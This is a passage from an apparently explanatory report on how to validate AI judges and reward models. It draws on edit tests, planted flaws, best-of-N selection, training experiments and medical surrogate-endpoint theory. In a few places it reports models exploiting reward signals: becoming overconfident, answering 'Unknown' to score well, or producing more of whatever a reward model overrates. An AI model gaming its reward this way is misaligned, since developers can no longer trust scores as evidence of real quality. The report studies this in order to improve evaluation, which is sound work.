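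The developer would also have to measure capability before and after the training. Suppose the training raises honesty by 1 in the units of the toy model but lowers capability by 0.4. Judge B's score changes by 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.06, a slight fall even though judge B does detect honesty. If capability fell by only 0.1, the score would rise by 0.21.

Training for exactly one trait is difficult. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards and found side effects with two of them:

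- Rewarding only correct answers made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than a model that put zero confidence in every answer.
- Rewarding only a version of the Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown," with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. When they rewarded correct answers as well, this fell to about 4%.

If someone used the second of these models to test a judge of calibration and the judge gave it a high score, they would not know whether the score was for the model's well-chosen confidence or just for how often it declined to guess.

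### Whether judges notice a changed claim

Editing answers is much cheaper than training models and gives tighter control over what changes. Most studies that do this measure how the judge responds to the edits but not how the edits affect an outcome.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of neutral edits but changed them after only 31.9% of relevant ones. If the original claim was that a method may improve performance in one river basin, a relevant edit could extend the claim to all basins, or keep it to one basin but say that the method substantially and consistently improves performance.

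Both percentages are necessary because a useless judge can score perfectly on either one alone. It could pass every neutral edit by never changing its verdict, or detect every change in quality by changing its verdict after every edit.

The 94.5% is partly a result of the design, because the researchers chose the grade cutoff between verdicts so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of neutral edits. The informative comparison is between the 31.9% of exaggerated claims that changed the verdict and the 5.5% of neutral edits that did. These judges respond to exaggerated claims but miss most of them.

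The judges varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 changing its verdict on 56.1% of the relevant edits and Llama 4 Scout on 9.3%. On average, the judges caught 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all," but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may." An honesty judge with this weakness would miss many overconfident claims.

### Flaws planted in research agents' work

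In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted larger flaws in longer documents. The documents came from AI research agents, which search the web, reason about what they find and write reports. For each test, a language model inserted one flaw into either the record of an agent's run or its final report. Two annotators with graduate-level training confirmed that the edited version contained the flaw, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major failure.

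The judges scored the two versions separately. A judge passed only if it gave the original a higher score, so ties counted as failures.

| Where the flaw was | Pairs | Best judge | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Using a strong model doesn't guarantee a good result. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the 14 judges tested, passed only 19.3% of the reasoning tests. Newer judges may well do better.

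When ties count as failures, a pass rate near 50% is not equivalent to guessing. Llama-3.1-70B passed none of the 140 reasoning tests. Random scores would have favored the original fairly often, so this judge must have given mostly equal scores. A judge can notice a flaw and still give equal scores if the scale is too coarse to show the difference.

Judges can also miss a flaw because the output is long. When the judges scored only the step that contained the flaw, GPT-5.4's pass rate on reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. Showing Gemini 3.1 Pro a short passage instead of the whole final report raised its pass rate from 32.5% to 56.9%. A judge of overall quality may reasonably give the same score to two long runs that differ in one step, but that is harder to justify if the developer is using the judge to find the flaw.

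The original runs were not perfect. The researchers checked only that each was free of the flaw they were about to insert. Any other mistakes barely affect the comparison, because they appear in both versions. But they mean that *Time to REFLECT* tests whether a judge notices one more flaw, not whether it can tell good work from bad.

### Swapping the evidence

A developer can also keep the answer the same and change what the judge compares it with. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested a judge of research questions this way.

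Several systems used astronomy papers from before 2021 to propose questions about the atmospheres of distant planets. GPT-4.1 then judged whether later research had taken up each question, based on the eight most similar papers from later years. But it might have said yes to any sensible-sounding question on a popular topic.

For each of 90 questions, Mao gave the judge the papers found for a different question. The share of positive verdicts fell from 74% (67 of 90) to 20% (18 of 90). The questions were worded the same both times, so most of the positive verdicts must have depended on the papers.

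Mao treats the remaining 20% as a measure of how generous the judge is, reasoning that the swapped papers can't be relevant to the question. That assumption seems a little too strict, because all the questions came from the same field and some of the swapped papers may have been relevant by chance. The 20% is better read as an upper limit on the judge's false positives in this test.

The drop also varied with the kind of question. Each row here covers 16 questions:

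| Kind of question | Positive with the right papers | Positive with swapped papers |
|---|---|---|
| About a specific conflict between earlier findings | 12 | 1 |
| Whether a highly cited result holds up | 11 | 5 |

The two kinds of question look equally successful with the right papers, but the judge still accepted nearly a third of the more generic ones with the wrong papers. A system could therefore raise its rate by asking vaguer questions, and the rates alone wouldn't reveal it. However, the numbers are small, and the drop for the generic questions could be due to chance.

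Swapping evidence doesn't require anyone to label the correct verdicts. That was useful here, because two people who labeled the same 90 questions barely agreed (a kappa of 0.17). But the swap changes so much that a judge can pass by noticing that the papers are about something else, even if it can't tell a question that later research answered from one that the research only touched on.

A change in verdicts also has to be larger than the variation between identical runs. When Mao reran the judge unchanged, 3 to 7% of the verdicts changed, and kappa with the original verdicts was at least 0.91. Kappa fell to 0.57 when Mao replaced the verdict names with neutral codes but kept their definitions. The judge was apparently relying on what the names suggested as well as the definitions.

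### Edits that change more than intended

An edit is a fair test only if it changes what the developer meant to change and nothing else, and such edits are hard to write. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* had a language model write the edits and three people check them. One type of neutral edit was supposed to make a sentence longer without changing its meaning, but the model added phrases like "as is well known," which look like filler but add a claim that isn't in the evidence. For 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the edit had changed how much was claimed.

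Rewriting the instructions three times didn't solve the problem. A program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%. Even then, the annotators disagreed about the padded sentences so often that the researchers dropped those sentences from the results.

Edits can also fail to change the quality they target. One type of edit turned a single observation into a general truth by changing the tense or the verb. In only 58% of these cases did most annotators agree that the claim had become stronger. If the researchers had kept the other cases, they would have blamed the judges for missing a difference that most annotators hadn't agreed was there.

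Controlling one side effect can create another. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing how well AI systems predict preferences, limited the length of the preferred answers so that a system couldn't succeed by favoring long ones. In the released pairs, always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

Planting a lie in an honesty test creates a similar problem. If a developer changes a figure in one paragraph but the conclusion still relies on the old one, the answer contradicts itself. A judge could lower the answer's score because of the contradiction without checking whether either figure is true. Changing the conclusion to match would remove the contradiction, but then more of the answer would differ from the original.

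If a language model rewrites only the dishonest versions, a judge might also respond to that model's phrasing instead of the dishonesty. A developer can guard against this by having the same model rewrite the same sentence without making it false. Suppose the judge's average score drops by 0.8 points after the dishonest rewrites and by 0.5 after the harmless ones. Only the 0.3-point difference is evidence that the judge detects dishonesty. If the developer also collects votes on the original and both rewrites, the same subtraction shows how much the dishonesty itself lowers users' approval of the model.

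## Changing the judge and measuring what its choices produce

Editing answers shows what a judge notices, but not whether using its scores produces good results. A developer can test that by keeping the answering model fixed and changing the judge. Several judges each choose among the model's answers, or each supply the feedback that trains a copy of it, and the developer measures how good the chosen answers or trained copies are. Differences in capability between answering models then can't explain why one judge gets better results than another.

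### Picking the best of several answers

The cheapest version of this experiment is best-of-N selection. The model writes N answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores and the outcome both follow bell curves, the kept answers beat randomly chosen ones by

gain = r × e(N)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the outcome among answers to the same prompt, and e(N) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of N random draws from a bell curve lies on average. The value of e(N) is 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.16 for 40. A judge whose scores separate strong models from weak ones but don't help rank one model's answers has an r of 0, so using it to choose among those answers gains nothing, however high its system-level correlation.

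One model's answers still differ in general quality, though. Suppose they vary in quality just as the models in the toy model varied in capability, with the same coefficients. With 16 answers per prompt, the gains in standard deviations are:

| Judge | Gain in votes | Gain in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.43 | 0 |
| Judge B | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| Perfect measure of honesty | 0.53 | 1.77 |

Judge A still looks excellent if the developer measures the outcome in votes. It fails only if the developer directly measures the honesty of the answers it kept, for instance by having experts check their claims. Most published experiments use broad outcomes, such as votes or test scores, so they show whether a judge is useful in general but not whether it measures a particular quality.

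Much of the evidence comes from reward models. A reward model is a language model that developers have trained to give each answer a single number. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which people or programs have marked the better one. Usually its scores are set up so that the probability of the first answer being preferred is

1 / (1 + e^(second score − first score))

Equal scores mean 50%, and a one-point lead means 73%. Developers use these scores for best-of-N selection and to train models to write answers that score higher.

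### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Training a model with every candidate judge is expensive, so developers want a cheap test that predicts how the trained model will turn out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark meant to do this, called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the same 128,000 answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top answer became the "chosen" one and an answer from a random lower rank became the "rejected" one. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

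| Reward model behind the training | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the untrained starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

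Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so four of the nine reward models, including by far the largest, produced no detectable improvement.

Frick and colleagues compared these scores with the reward models' performance on 16,038 older Arena votes on answers from 20 well-known models. Accuracy, the share of those votes a reward model agreed with, was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77. They also had each reward model rank the 20 models and checked how well its ranking matched the voters'. This measure, the usual system-level correlation, predicted almost nothing about the trained models.

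This result casts doubt on validating judges by ranking models, but nine reward models are too few to establish it firmly. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of 0.22 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.77 and −0.66 to 0.66 for the correlation of zero. Six of the nine also come in pairs from the same developer. Frick and colleagues chose reward models that scored well on RewardBench, which leaves less variation for any test to detect. Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

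Part of the gap plausibly arises because a judge used in training chooses among answers from one model, where the ability to tell strong models from weak ones doesn't help. This can't explain all of it, because the accuracy test also compared answers from different models. Another test by Frick and colleagues used 32 answers from a single model, each marked right or wrong by a program, and it predicted the votes less well than accuracy did.

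Accuracy may owe some of its advantage to the human votes and the Arena scores reflecting the same tastes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for writing style, the scores' correlations with agreement on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with the right-or-wrong test stayed the same.

### Selection is easier to predict than training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses of reward models on a larger scale. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, math and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores 25%.

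Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from a single model with 8 billion parameters, on tests that included math, coding and factual recall. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the test results of the answers they chose. The correlation varied by skill, and the math part of the benchmark predicted results in math and coding especially well. Two parts were weaker predictors, but the researchers note that none of the tests directly measured the skills in those parts. An honesty judge would look weak for the same reason if its choices were scored on math.

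They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Very poor reward models led to lower averages than decent ones, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar averages of about 60.

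Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave markedly worse training results because they came from a different lineage than the model being trained. Even a subtle mismatch could matter. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained the starting Tulu model poorly, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the Tulu model.

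Best-of-N selection chooses only among answers that the unchanged model would write. Training moves the model toward new kinds of answers, and if the reward model overrates one kind, the model will produce more of it. So a judge that works well in selection still needs a separate test before a developer trains a model on its scores. Malik and colleagues suggest that developers apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

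### Less accurate verdicts that train better models

A judge's usefulness can depend on more than its accuracy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this by keeping the judge model fixed and changing only how it gave its verdicts. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. One comparison was between judges that marked each criterion true or false and judges that rated it from 0 to 10.

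Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but models trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

Ties are the most likely reason. The training method has the model write eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the model can't learn which answer in those pairs is better. Ratings produced fewer ties in every setting. A judge that gives the answers different scores can therefore be more useful for training than a slightly more accurate one that gives many of them the same score.

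However, the effect is small. In the medical tests, the average score typically changed by less than 0.01. When a weaker judge is also included, ratings won only 10 of 16 comparisons, a result that coin flips would match or beat 23% of the time.

Accuracy and usefulness rose and fell together in other comparisons. When the judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of separately, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the resulting models did better in only six of 16 comparisons. Having the judge state its verdict before explaining it produced the best models in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight.

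Zhang and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection with two judges. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40, a factor of 2.2. The bell-curve formula predicts a factor of 2.1, so the judges seem to have been about as good at choosing among 40 answers as among 4.

But all these experiments measured the outcome with scores from GPT-OSS-120B, which is closely related to one of the judges and was one of the three models that supplied the reference verdicts. The judges and this grader also used the same kind of criteria. If they are biased toward the same irrelevant feature, selection will favor that feature and the grader will score it as an improvement.

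### Stronger models make better judges

Keeping the answering model fixed rules out its capability as an explanation, but the judges still differ in capability. A stronger language model is likely to do better on a test of judging and also to make better choices when a developer uses it as a judge, so capability is still a common cause of both.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had ten judges choose among ten answers from the same model, and repeated this with up to eight answering models. They compared each judge's picks with the model's default answer, which it gives when it always takes the likeliest next word:

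helpfulness = (judge's picks − default) / (best available − default)

If the default answer is right 60% of the time, at least one of the ten answers is right 80% of the time, and the judge's picks are right 63% of the time, then the judge's helpfulness is 0.15. Choosing at random scored −0.193 because the default answers were better than average.

| Judge | Helpfulness with 8 billion parameters | With 70 billion |
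|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 0.039 | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge | 0.035 | 0.171 |

On RewardBench, the two Skywork judges were only about 4 percentage points apart. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench makes small judges look good because each pair contains answers from two different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style. Two answers from the same model offer fewer such clues. The best judges also scored nearly perfectly on RewardBench, which would by itself narrow the differences between them.

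Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, turned 40 chat models into reward models to see how much the underlying model matters. They used the same training data for every model and tuned the learning rate for each. The chat models' scores on many ordinary benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with the resulting reward models' scores on RewardBench. So a chat model's benchmark scores predict fairly well how good a judge it will be after training.

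Benchmark scores were much weaker predictors of reward-model quality among the top models. The models that led on any one benchmark overlapped only partly with those that made the best reward models, even when the correlation across all 40 was high. Predicting from five features together (two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters) improved the overlap. A model's specific strengths also carry over to reward models built on it. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong at math, judged math better than reward models ten times as large.

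These results weaken the evidence from the correlation of 0.87 in Malik and colleagues' best-of-N experiment. If a reward model's benchmark score and the results of its choices each correlated at 0.93 with the strength of the underlying model, and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.86. The benchmark could still be a good guide to which reward model to pick. But the correlation would be the same if a developer gave the benchmark a narrower name, such as "honesty judging," so the correlation alone does not show that the benchmark measures what its name says.

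### Abilities that rise together and one that doesn't

Different tests of a judge can also agree because of general capability. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored seven judges on eight abilities. They mostly used pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error, such as an invented fact, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing condition. They also checked whether a judge stayed correct when they swapped the order of the answers or padded the wrong one to twice its length.

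The seven judges ranked in nearly the same order on four abilities: spotting false facts, ignoring length, ignoring order, and explaining correct verdicts well. Rank correlations between the abilities were 0.83 to 0.96, and Li and colleagues call the four a "general-capability cluster." If a developer tried to validate a test of factual judging by comparing it with a test of whether judges ignore length, the two would agree closely, even though they are supposed to measure different things.

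The exception was noticing omissions, tested with pairs in which the worse answer lacked an important condition, such as a group of patients who shouldn't take a drug. The judges that did best on omissions tended to do worst on false facts, with a rank correlation of −0.86. On a separate set of harder pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy but caught only 36.7% of the omissions, while GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overall accuracy and caught 51.7%.

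Weak judges probably don't understand omissions better. Deleting a condition probably makes an answer a bit shorter, so a judge that simply prefers longer answers would pass this test without noticing what was missing. The three judges most easily fooled by padding were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and two of them had the best results on omissions in the harder set. Li and colleagues caution that correlations across seven judges describe only these seven. The judges' exact ranking on omissions changed when a different model wrote the flawed answers, though Sonnet again came last.

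### Changing one feature of the judge

Developers can address this confound by comparing versions of one judge, just as they can compare versions of one answering model. The versions should share an underlying model and differ in one respect, such as the instructions, the rating scale or the training data. Zhang and colleagues compare verdict formats this way.

For an honesty judge, the most useful feature to change is the criterion. A developer could give one language model two sets of instructions, one to score honesty and the other to score overall quality. Each version then picks one of the same 16 answers to each prompt, and experts check the picks for false claims. Suppose they find a false claim in 20% of randomly chosen answers, 15% of the picks for overall quality and 9% of the picks for honesty. Both versions have the same underlying capability, so the difference of 6 percentage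 points between their picks comes from the change in instructions.

Even this comparison can mislead if the new instructions also change something else. For example, the judge might use more of the scale and so produce fewer ties. The developer should therefore compare how often each version of the judge produces ties, and break those ties at random.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) changed the training data. They built ten reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true human preference and the other nine as imperfect judges of it, which gave 90 pairs.

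The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that remained when an imperfect judge replaced the true scores. For example, if the starting model's answers average 2 points on the "true" scale, and training raises them to 6 with the true scores but only to 5 with the imperfect ones, the share is 75%. The imperfect judges' accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for training with PPO. So accuracy still matters when the underlying model is fixed, but judges with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

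Wen and colleagues also split the prompts by subject, so one can check whether skill at judging math predicts math results better than other judging skills do.

| Subject on which accuracy was measured | Rank correlation with best-of-N results in math | With PPO results in math |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Hard chat questions | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Safety | 0.28 | 0.31 |
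| Code | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In best-of-N selection, accuracy in math is clearly the best of the five predictors, as one would expect if the math test measures something specific to math. With PPO, it is the worst of the five. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the different kinds of prompt affect one another during training. The results for code are more encouraging, since accuracy in code is the best predictor for both best-of-N selection and PPO.

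The flipped labels were random mistakes, whereas real judges usually make systematic ones, such as favoring long answers. Selection and training both exploit systematic mistakes, so a real judge could do more damage than these experiments imply for a judge of the same accuracy. The "true" preference was also a reward model built on the same Llama model, and it may have shared some of the judges' flaws.

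### What medicine learned about stand-in measures

A judge can choose answers well and still be a poor guide to whether a change has improved a model. Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about.

Two drugs for irregular heartbeats, encainide and flecainide, are a notorious example. Irregular heartbeats predicted deaths among untreated heart patients, and the drugs reduced them. But in a randomized trial, patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those who took a placebo, according to Healthy Skepticism, a group that scrutinizes drug promotion. The reduction in irregular heartbeats was therefore misleading evidence about whether the drugs helped patients.

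Fleming and DeMets warned about such cases in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). In *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, DeMets writes that a surrogate must predict the outcome and must also capture all of the treatment's effects on that outcome. A correlation across models is evidence only about the first requirement.

Prentice had already proposed a formal definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement is a surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. For an AI judge, the treatment is a change to a model, such as a new training method, and the measurement is the judge's average score. The change should affect the score if and only if it affects the outcome.

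In the toy model, judge A fails when the outcome is votes, because its score doesn't respond to changes in honesty that move the votes. Judge B passes because its score moves by exactly as much as the votes do. But if the outcome is honesty itself, judge B also fails, because its score rises whenever a model gets stronger.

Prentice also gave conditions that researchers can check in data. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* puts them in plain form:

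- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that models with the same judge score get the same votes on average, whether or not they had the new training. Even judge B falls slightly short. Suppose training raises both its score and the votes by 0.3. Judge B's score correlates with the votes at 0.9, so the rise in the score accounts for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of the gain in votes. The remaining 0.03 is an effect of training that the score does not capture because it is noisy.

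Judge B therefore fits Prentice's definition but not the last condition. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that the definition and the conditions are equivalent only when the outcomes are binary, such as alive or dead, and that the conditions are hard to verify. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard "very high, and probably unrealistic." A developer who insisted on it would reject every judge, so it is more useful for asking what a score might miss.

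According to the carotid study, a surrogate can also be valid for one treatment but not for another. Similarly, scores on *RewardBench 2* predicted the results of selection well but the results of training poorly.

Medical statisticians have since developed a less demanding approach. They collect many trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true outcome. A developer can do the same by making a series of changes to one starting model, such as training it on honest examples, giving it extra math practice or shortening its answers. After each change, the developer measures how much the judge's score and the expert-checked honesty have changed. If the two usually move together, the score is a reasonable guide to how similar changes affect honesty. If the math practice raises the score while honesty stays the same, the score can't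 be trusted for that kind of training.
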